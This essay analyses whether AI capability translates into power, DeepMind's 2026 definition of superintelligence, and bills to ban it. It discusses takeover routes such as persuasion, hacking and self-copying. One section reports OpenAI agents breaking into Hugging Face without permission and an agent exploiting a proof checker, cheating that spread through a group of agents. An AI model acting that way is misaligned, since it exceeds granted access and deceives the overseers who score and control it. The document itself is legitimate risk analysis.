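Most of the arguments so far assume that a sufficiently capable AI could turn its capability into power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and with people still in control. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

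### Tools, institutions and access

Capability is how well a system can do a task. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they argue that AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence. An AI that can design a dangerous virus has that capability even if it has no access to a laboratory, but it has power over the outside world only once it can get the virus made.

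Narayanan and Kapoor object to the picture in which AI climbs a ladder of intelligence past mice, chimpanzees and people. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone rank them on one scale. They add that human ability depends on tools as well as the brain. People today forecast elections with polls, statistics and computers, which Stone Age people with much the same brains didn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who are using it, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

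*Existential and/or Normal Technology* locates the central disagreement in the essay's diagram of how greater capability might lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, and look for ways to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a capable system gets.

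They also expect society to grant that power slowly. In a presentation that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a sequence in which a new method appears, such as language models, companies build products from it, individuals try them out, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. Safety concerns can delay any of these steps. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads can have serious consequences and developers could expand their tests only gradually.

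Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore say little about recursive self-improvement, although they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves it.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that institutions making important decisions about people, such as judging who is likely to reoffend, mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT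 for clinical decisions, and says this use mostly bypassed their institutions. Estimates of adoption evidently depend a lot on what counts as use, since Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

For an argument about catastrophe, who adopts AI matters more than how many people do. AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research straight away. Slow adoption in hospitals is no evidence against that. But a highly capable system inside a company still has to gain power outside it, and the reply relies on a further claim that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. The dispute therefore depends on whether a system could use its capabilities to gain access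 to power, and persuasion is one obvious way to do so.

### How far intelligence gets anyone

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, had already questioned whether intelligence explains human power. She imagines a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American is far more powerful because of what other people have discovered, built and organised, so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any human to outdo a whole society. Even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it, the Manhattan Project still took about a hundred thousand people several years.

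Differences in intelligence among people don't seem to bring overwhelming power either. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She argues that human ability varies widely, at least in chess, which counters the objection that people are too similar for such figures to be informative. The gap between the best and worst chess players is about 2,000 rating points, while by one guess an amateur is only 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. Still, the income figures come from people who live under the same laws and need each other's cooperation, so they are weak evidence about an AI that is well outside the human range and can ignore the laws.

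The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about politics in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*. He argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. He also thinks intelligence does much more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, without any single AI outthinking the rest of the world.

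A reader replied that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and transfer its memories. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. Her account of human success is therefore a much stronger objection to arguments about a lone machine genius than to Karnofsky's argument, which involves millions of copies.

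Access remains a problem for the copies too. Grace points out that AIs may have no legal rights or wages, so the income from their work would go to their owners. People might also choose not to listen to them. She sees no reason to assume that greater intelligence must eventually overcome a disadvantage in money, allies and trust.

She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the right comparison is with people who have the latest AI tools, which would narrow the gap. In chess, for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a program could still do better than a program alone. Today the human partner adds little. If the same happens with other skills, people with AI will keep up only because the AI does the work. The comparison also assumes that the AI is on their side, which a misaligned AI would not be. To keep up with a misaligned AI, people would need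 other systems that were both trustworthy and nearly as capable.

### How much room there is above human performance

No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, because perfect play always gets at least a draw. Grace uses the word "headroom" for how much better than people one could be at a task. She thinks there is little headroom in designing forks, which are already about as good as they can be, and perhaps little in predicting chaotic systems such as the weather. There is more in tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck, or where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but doesn't consider this obvious.

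Even a little headroom can matter in a contest. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each round has about a 99.9 percent chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds. A small edge helps an AI much less if it gets only one attempt at a takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their view of human ability to two skills that often appear in takeover stories. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions allow for AI to beat untrained people, or to beat trained people by a trivial margin. They argue that much of the error in these tasks is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random, and that trained people already perform close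 to the limit.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, shows what they mean. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose the true probability *p* of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 0.7, has one of 0.21. No amount of intelligence would remove the remaining 0.21, which is almost all of the first forecaster's error.

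But what counts as irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose these events are of two equally common kinds, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and a better forecaster can tell them apart. Her expected score falls to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. An AI could therefore beat a limit that seemed fixed if it found patterns in public information that people had missed.

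AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have put it at the level of professional pundits. Since then superforecasters have beaten the pundits, and teams with better methods have beaten single superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this history supports them, because people improved by using better data, training and tools. They don't think the limit is fixed, but they argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward vast amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get nearly all the accuracy that the data allows. Their argument explains why people have kept improving, but it doesn't establish that they are near the limit now.

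### The forecasting and persuasion evidence

ForecastBench tests language models on events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't be in their training data. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continued, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from late 2025 to early 2028.

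In 2025 the forecasting prediction still held, though the gap between AI and human forecasters was narrowing. The models in that comparison are now well behind the best, so their scores don't show whether the prediction still holds in late 2026. AI matching human forecasters would not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor deny only that AI will do meaningfully better. ForecastBench also includes questions about economic data and the weather. A closer test would use only geopolitical questions and compare AI working alone with teams of trained forecasters using their own tools.

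The evidence has been less favorable to the persuasion prediction. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,242 people. Some took a quiz and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for a particular answer. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Overall, quiz takers chose the persuader's answer about 8 percentage points more often when the persuader was the model. The gap was about 10 points when that answer was wrong and agreeing cost the quiz taker money.

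This is close to the task in the prediction, because the model persuaded people to act against their own interest. The result weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or fraudsters, and losing a small quiz bonus is far less serious than handing over the keys to a laboratory.

In another experiment, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. The human debaters again had no special training, and changing someone's opinion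 is easier than getting them to harm themselves.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions added up to 27 percent, though the methods that worked best also tended to make them less accurate. The same technology can therefore be more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot. It is still unclear how trained people compare with the technology at its most persuasive.

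An AI might recruit more people than a human could, even if it were no more persuasive in each conversation, because it could hold far more of them. If it recruited one person in 10,000 and talked to ten million, it would gain 1,000 helpers. A human recruiter with the same success rate who spoke to 20 people a day would need about 1,370 years. However, the AI would also alert 9,999 people for each one it recruited, unless it could hide what it was asking for.

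### Whether capability can win access

The parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. AI Futures Project draws on it to defend the concept of superintelligence. There may be no answer to whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, or whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but a jumbo jet is certainly larger than a person, and Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

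This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, since a concept can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones. It doesn't answer the claim about power, because a system, like a jumbo jet without fuel, could be extremely capable and still lack the means to harm anyone.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which appeared before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, criticises a related objection it calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence. They could decline to build it, refuse it weapons, avoid fully automating the economy or switch it off.

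The philosophers doubt that chances to intervene after a superintelligence exists would help much. They infer from Bostrom's broad definition that such a system would be excellent at persuasion, planning and finding security flaws. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems instead of waiting for permission, and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great harm.

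This reply works against anyone who accepts that a superintelligence could exist but hopes to contain it. It works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AI will become far better than well-equipped people at persuasion. The philosophers assume that superiority by definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor are asking them to show it. Hacking is a stronger example than persuasion, because a security flaw can give an attacker access that nobody chose to grant. But defenders can use AI to find the same flaws, so the outcome still depends on who has the better systems and acts first.

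The philosophers see more promise in stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they doubt that people would recognise when to stop. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and no leading developer joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

### The arguments it touches

The objection does most damage to Bostrom's argument and to Yudkowsky and Soares's, since both expect a machine to get from superior thinking to control of the world largely by its own efforts. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt each step in which the machine talks its way out, finds helpers or builds a weapon without slow experiments. They don't show that all of these steps are impossible, and the takeover needs only one route that works. (Thorstad's doubts about growth are separate, and someone could accept either objection without the other.)

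Carlsmith already distinguishes intelligence from power. The objection applies mainly to his fifth premise, that power-seeking AI would grow strong enough to disempower nearly everyone. Karnofsky's AI copies don't have to forecast or persuade better than trained people, so a limit on these skills near the human level wouldn't stop them. They do need machines, money and a safe base, and the same doubts about access apply to how they would get these.

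Kulveit and colleagues' argument hardly depends on the step from capability to power that Narayanan and Kapoor attack, because in their account institutions hand power to AI willingly. Slow adoption gives people more chances to notice and respond, but they could still lose their influence over several decades. The objection also does little to address the risk that a head of government could use AI to stage a coup, since a head of government already has the authority that an AI would lack.

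Misuse can also happen before organisations change, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they explain that their argument about misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence, not on slow adoption. They want governments to invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their security flaws. The gap between capability and power offers some protection against biological attacks, which also require materials, equipment and practical skill, but less against cyberattacks, which may require only a computer and a connection.

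Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that people can control AI through measures such as auditing and monitoring without first solving alignment. AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are useful for systems near human level but expects them to fail against much more capable ones.

How long the objection will hold is also uncertain. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but criticises the inference that AI is therefore continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than in 2025 and say they do not know what comes after it, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. Grace thinks enough of her doubts might resolve in the dangerous direction to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could consider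 it overwhelmingly likely.

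## Google DeepMind's 2026 definition and how current systems measure up

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank minds on a single scale. Fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind try to do so in *From AGI to ASI*, released in June 2026 and since revised. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by a contest it would have to win against human experts, and support the definition with a mathematical measure of intelligence. The contest can also be used to judge the AI systems of late 2026, which have solved long-standing problems in mathematics but still have trouble planning reliably.

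### A contest with tens of thousands of experts

The definition compares a superintelligence with an imaginary team of tens of thousands of experts who coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence must be able to reliably outperform this team in virtually every domain of human activity, in about a tenth of the time or less. The researchers liken the team to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. A team of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have about a year to produce something better.

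The researchers chose a large group as the comparison because it is hard to say what counts as one AI. A single system might run as millions of copies that share what they learn, and it is unclear whether to compare that with a person or an organisation. The researchers avoid the question by setting a high standard. The system has to beat the best that a large group could achieve, whether through teamwork or through its most brilliant member.

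Groups can be much harder to beat than individuals. Suppose a problem needs one rare idea, and each of 20,000 experts independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it within ten years. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86 percent

A machine with a 50 percent chance of success would be 5,000 times as likely to succeed as any one expert, but less likely than the team.

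The 2010 limit on technology keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and in the extreme case a team with unlimited access to new technology could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. The researchers judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

They also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. Chess programs come close to this in their own domain, since a human partner now adds little. The researchers rejected the definition partly because it could set a much higher bar, since people who use AI well might keep contributing long after the AI had surpassed any research field of 2010. They also thought it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even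 if people could add no thinking of their own, it would still take people to get work out of the system that people find worthwhile.

A system that won the contest would still have limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, building things takes time and energy, measurements are never perfectly precise, and no program can answer every mathematical question. The researchers say it is not certain that a superintelligence could cure ageing or reshape matter at will with tiny robots, an ability close to the one in Yudkowsky's takeover story. But they admit that such limits seldom settle what a system could do in practice. Perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer, but programs that take shortcuts still beat every human player, and a takeover plan wouldn't have to be perfect either.

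One of these limits makes the definition's tenfold speed standard harder to apply to medicine than to mathematics. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who runs it, so a system could finish ten times faster only by doing without the trial. The researchers offer the factor of ten as a rough figure.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Two of the fourteen researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had published the measure behind the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze, and the total reward in each one is at most 1. The agent's score is

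Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

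The example below has only three environments, with made-up complexities far smaller than real ones. The specialist plays perfect chess and does almost nothing else. The learner picks up simple patterns but can't play chess.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the button that pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
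| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Win at chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.038. The learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8, or 0.275, about seven times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected reward, gets the highest possible score. Even AIXI would not succeed in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which answering "yes" earns the player ten dollars in each of the first twelve rounds but gets the player shot in the thirteenth. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer in that round, and a less intelligent player who answers "no" survives by luck.

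The DeepMind researchers use the measure to argue that machine intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the far end, so they need only a large difference in score between AGI and ASI, not an exact threshold. Nobody could apply the formula literally, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

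The ranking can also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with chess built in, chess might take 2 bits and the first button game 10. The specialist would then score 0.263 and the learner 0.076. Switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves a game's weight, so even a few bits can change the ranking.

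A more serious drawback for arguments about risk is that a dangerous agent could score low on this measure. An environment detailed enough to contain armies and power stations would probably take a very long program to describe, so skill at seizing control of it would add almost nothing to an agent's score. A high score could come mostly from skill in worlds that don't exist. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of AI's impact on ours. The contest with human experts avoids this problem because it counts only things people do.

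### Two other scales

An earlier scale that Legg helped write sets an easier test. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems against people who have the relevant skill. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A system at the top level, "superhuman", outperforms every human.

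Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately. They class the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, while a superintelligence would have to be superhuman at most cognitive tasks. They compare machines with individual people, so the machine with a 50 percent chance of finding the rare idea would be superhuman on that problem by their standard but would still fail DeepMind's test.

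*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, objects that "narrow" and "general" leave nothing in between, and divides generality into five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, presents the two schemes side by side. The middle levels matter for arguments about risk because Carlsmith's systems could fall there if they excelled at hacking, strategy and persuasion but were poor at most other things.

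*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) was inspired by the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by the energy they can use. Chojecki scores AI systems from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, planning, memory and the ability to revise themselves, and combines the scores using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems. With equal weights, a system that scored 1 on nine qualities and 0.01 on the tenth would have an ordinary average of 0.90 but an index of only 0.63, below a system that scored 0.7 on everything.

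Chojecki's levels run from fixed office automation at 0 to full AGI at 4, with superintelligence at 5. A level 5 system must beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically clear margin and keep improving itself, mostly without diminishing returns. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would not have counted as a superintelligence when it took over the world, because it could not yet improve itself much.

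| | Superior to whom | In which domains | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From AGI to ASI* | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all human activity | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual human | Most cognitive tasks | Any margin |
| Chojecki | Teams of experts working under the same conditions | Every family of tasks in a fixed set of tests | A statistically clear margin, with continuing self-improvement |

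Chojecki also proves that a system at level 3, which he calls "baby AGI", will reach level 5 in finite time if certain conditions hold. One condition is that each quality keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources until it reaches the required level. A score of 0.5 that always gains at least 0.01 per unit will reach 0.9 within 40 units. But if the gains are 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, the score never gets beyond 0.7. Because the condition rules out the diminishing returns that Thorstad expects, the theorem is not evidence that he is wrong.

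### What current systems can do

No AI system meets DeepMind's definition as of December 2026. The researchers call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, let alone a superintelligence. These models come closest to meeting the definition in mathematics. OpenAI has announced new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The AI results listed in *From AGI to ASI* include a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. AI has also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

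Experts had failed to solve some of these problems, so the results are evidence that AI could beat the imaginary team at mathematics, but they aren't conclusive. No coordinated team of tens of thousands of experts ever worked on any of these problems. The contest also requires reliable success, and a list of solved problems leaves out the ones that AI tried and failed to solve. The best systems could plausibly beat the team at proving some theorems, but nobody has shown that they could do so reliably.

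Current AI systems may be less capable of inventing new concepts. Margaret Boden, who studied creativity, distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas and creating a new field. The DeepMind researchers use her distinction and place AI's achievements so far, including its proofs, mostly in the first two categories. In 2025, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested testing for the third by asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He thought AI at the time clearly couldn't. A system that failed this test could still be dangerous, because hacking and persuasion don't require the ability to devise new theories of physics.

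Current systems are further from meeting the definition on long projects. AI can already do some large programming jobs quickly, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But the DeepMind researchers say today's models still have trouble planning reliably, working with very large amounts of material and learning from experience after training. Giving a model more computing power to think about a problem improves its performance only up to a point.

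DeepMind's contest involves 200,000 years of human work, which makes reliability very important. If a system got each step of a project right 99 percent of the time, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake would be

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004 percent

That is about one in 23,000. The calculation understates what AI systems can do, because they can check their work and try again, and a single mistake need not ruin a project. But systems that have trouble planning cannot yet replace a research field.

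They can help to speed one up, though. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI described in September how it uses AI to accelerate its own research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has published an independent assessment of the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic.

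Such measurements are directly relevant to the dispute between Bostrom and Thorstad over whether progress will slow as good ideas become harder to find. The DeepMind researchers point out that a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, whereas training people takes years. Faster research would amount to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement brought about the next one faster. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then held steady, people and AI together would do ten years of work in five. DeepMind's contest requires a machine to do that work alone in one year.

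Physical work may be a further weakness. Morris and colleagues noted that AI's physical abilities seemed to lag behind its other ones, but their levels leave out physical tasks, so they would not count this against a system. This weakness matters more for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which requires machines to replace people in physical jobs too.

Results this uneven make it hard to say when a system meets the definition. Nobody will hire 20,000 experts for ten years to run the contest, and the DeepMind researchers doubt that people would recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane tasks. Existing tests mostly compare AI answers with human ones, which doesn't work when no human can supply the answer. One failure at something people can typically do shows that a system falls below a given level, as Morris and colleagues point out, but no finite list of successes proves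 that it has reached one. This is also a problem for any law that depends on such a definition.

### Harm below the bar

AI systems that fall well short of DeepMind's definition of superintelligence have already acted against the wishes of the people running them. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission. OpenAI has since published its findings and announced steps to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment. METR separately investigated how the agents reasoned and worked together.

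The DeepMind researchers see such events as part of a pattern. People give groups of agents a goal, an automated way to score progress and a lot of computing power. When ordinary methods fail, the agents start to coordinate and look for other ways to raise the score. An automated scoring system mostly checks for behaviour its designers expected, so it can miss behaviour they didn't expect. This resembles the boat-racing program that circled for points, except that the agents can now act on the internet.

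However, agents don't always join in. *From AGI to ASI* describes a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a flaw in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several other agents, on their own initiative, pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought the agents could have stopped the cheating if they had had a way to punish it or reach the experimenters.

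This is modest evidence against the assumption that copies would all support a plot. But developers can't rely on objectors if nobody hears them. A simulated conference is also low-stakes, and agents planning a takeover might choose their confidants more carefully.

Morris and colleagues expected misalignment to become a risk later, with fully autonomous agents, which they thought exceptional AGI or superintelligence would probably make possible. Below the expert level, they expected the dangers to come mostly from how people used AI. The Hugging Face hack is evidence against that order, because agents acted without permission when, according to the DeepMind researchers, AI had not yet reached AGI. The hack doesn't refute the paper's further claim that existential dangers are most likely to emerge at the top two levels, since nothing in 2026 came close to an existential catastrophe.

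Harm from AI systems that fall short of superintelligence could also become more common even if the best systems don't improve. The DeepMind researchers conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only a few companies can now afford would be available to almost anyone, including people who want to misuse them.

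### What winning the contest would be enough for

A system that won DeepMind's contest could out-think a large research field, but it would not necessarily meet Bostrom's standard of complete world domination. The contest limits its human opponents to 2010 technology, while people resisting a takeover would have the AI of their own day, armies and control of the power supply. Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison is with people who use the latest tools, which the 2010 limit deliberately excludes.

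In other ways, the definition requires more than a system would need to cause a catastrophe. The system must excel in virtually every domain, so one that was worse than experts at architecture or medicine would not qualify, however good it was at cyberattacks. The systems Carlsmith and Karnofsky describe could be dangerous without meeting the definition. Morris and colleagues also think existential danger probably begins below superintelligence, with systems that outperform 99 percent of skilled adults.

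The definition doesn't require a system to have plans of its own, either. The DeepMind researchers accept that a superintelligence might only answer questions, though they expect economic pressure to favour systems that act with little supervision. They add that such a system could be unsafe even if its only goal were to predict accurately, because it would have a reason to make the world more predictable and to steer its users towards questions with easier answers.

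## The proposals of 2025 and 2026 to ban superintelligence

A law against superintelligence has to tell developers which systems they may not build. No regulator could enforce such a law by running DeepMind's ten-year contest, and a court can imprison the wrong person under a vague definition, even if the same definition does no harm in an argument.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement itself is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that this will be done "safely and controllably".

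More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. It helped that signatories didn't have to share the same fear, since the preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

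The two conditions are separate, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. The first condition may be impossible to meet. If Aguirre is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, there will never be an honest consensus that one can be built controllably, and the prohibition would be permanent even though it sounds temporary.

The preamble's definition would take effect too late if it were used as a rule for developers. A company learns what a model can do largely by training it. It could train one model after another, honestly believing that each would fall short of superintelligence, until one reached it. A law meant to prevent the first superintelligence therefore has to prohibit something that comes earlier.

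### Two tests in the American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) in September 2026. They had announced it on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

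According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill defines a superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second condition stops a company from evading the ban by shipping a system with its best abilities switched off.

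The summary's wording covers AGI, though Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses even AGI. As summarized, the bill treats the two as the same, or at least bans both under the name "superintelligence". One argument for banning both is Karnofsky's view that human-level systems could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. But people who signed the 2025 statement did not agree to a ban on both.

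Accounts of the bill differ on this point. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. If the law requires a system to exceed human ability, an AGI that only equals it would be legal. Few such systems would stay legal for long, because one that has caught up with people in many fields is likely to overtake them in some of those fields soon afterwards.

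Which humans the system is compared with matters more. Suppose a system outperforms the median adult at 85 of 100 representative tasks, a typical professional at 55 and the best specialist at 15. It exceeds human performance at most tasks by the first two standards but not by the third. "Human cognitive performance" could mean any of the three, and the prosecution and defence in a trial would choose different ones.

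The second test, as Sanders and Casar describe it, covers AI that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which they say includes toppling or undermining the US government. Like Cappelen and colleagues' definition of "extremely powerful" systems, it specifies the result but not the abilities needed to produce it, so it can cover a system that is very good at strategy and hacking but very bad at chemistry. A system that could disempower humanity meets the test even if it is perfectly obedient.

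But the example of undermining the government is much easier to meet than the rest of the test. A system that ran a very effective disinformation campaign might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

Regulators also can't let a system try to disempower humanity and see whether it succeeds. They would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, which sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose an examination catches 95 percent of the systems that could do it. If companies submit twenty such systems over the years, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

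1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

This is a good reason to have an earlier tripwire as well, and the bill has one.

### Precursors

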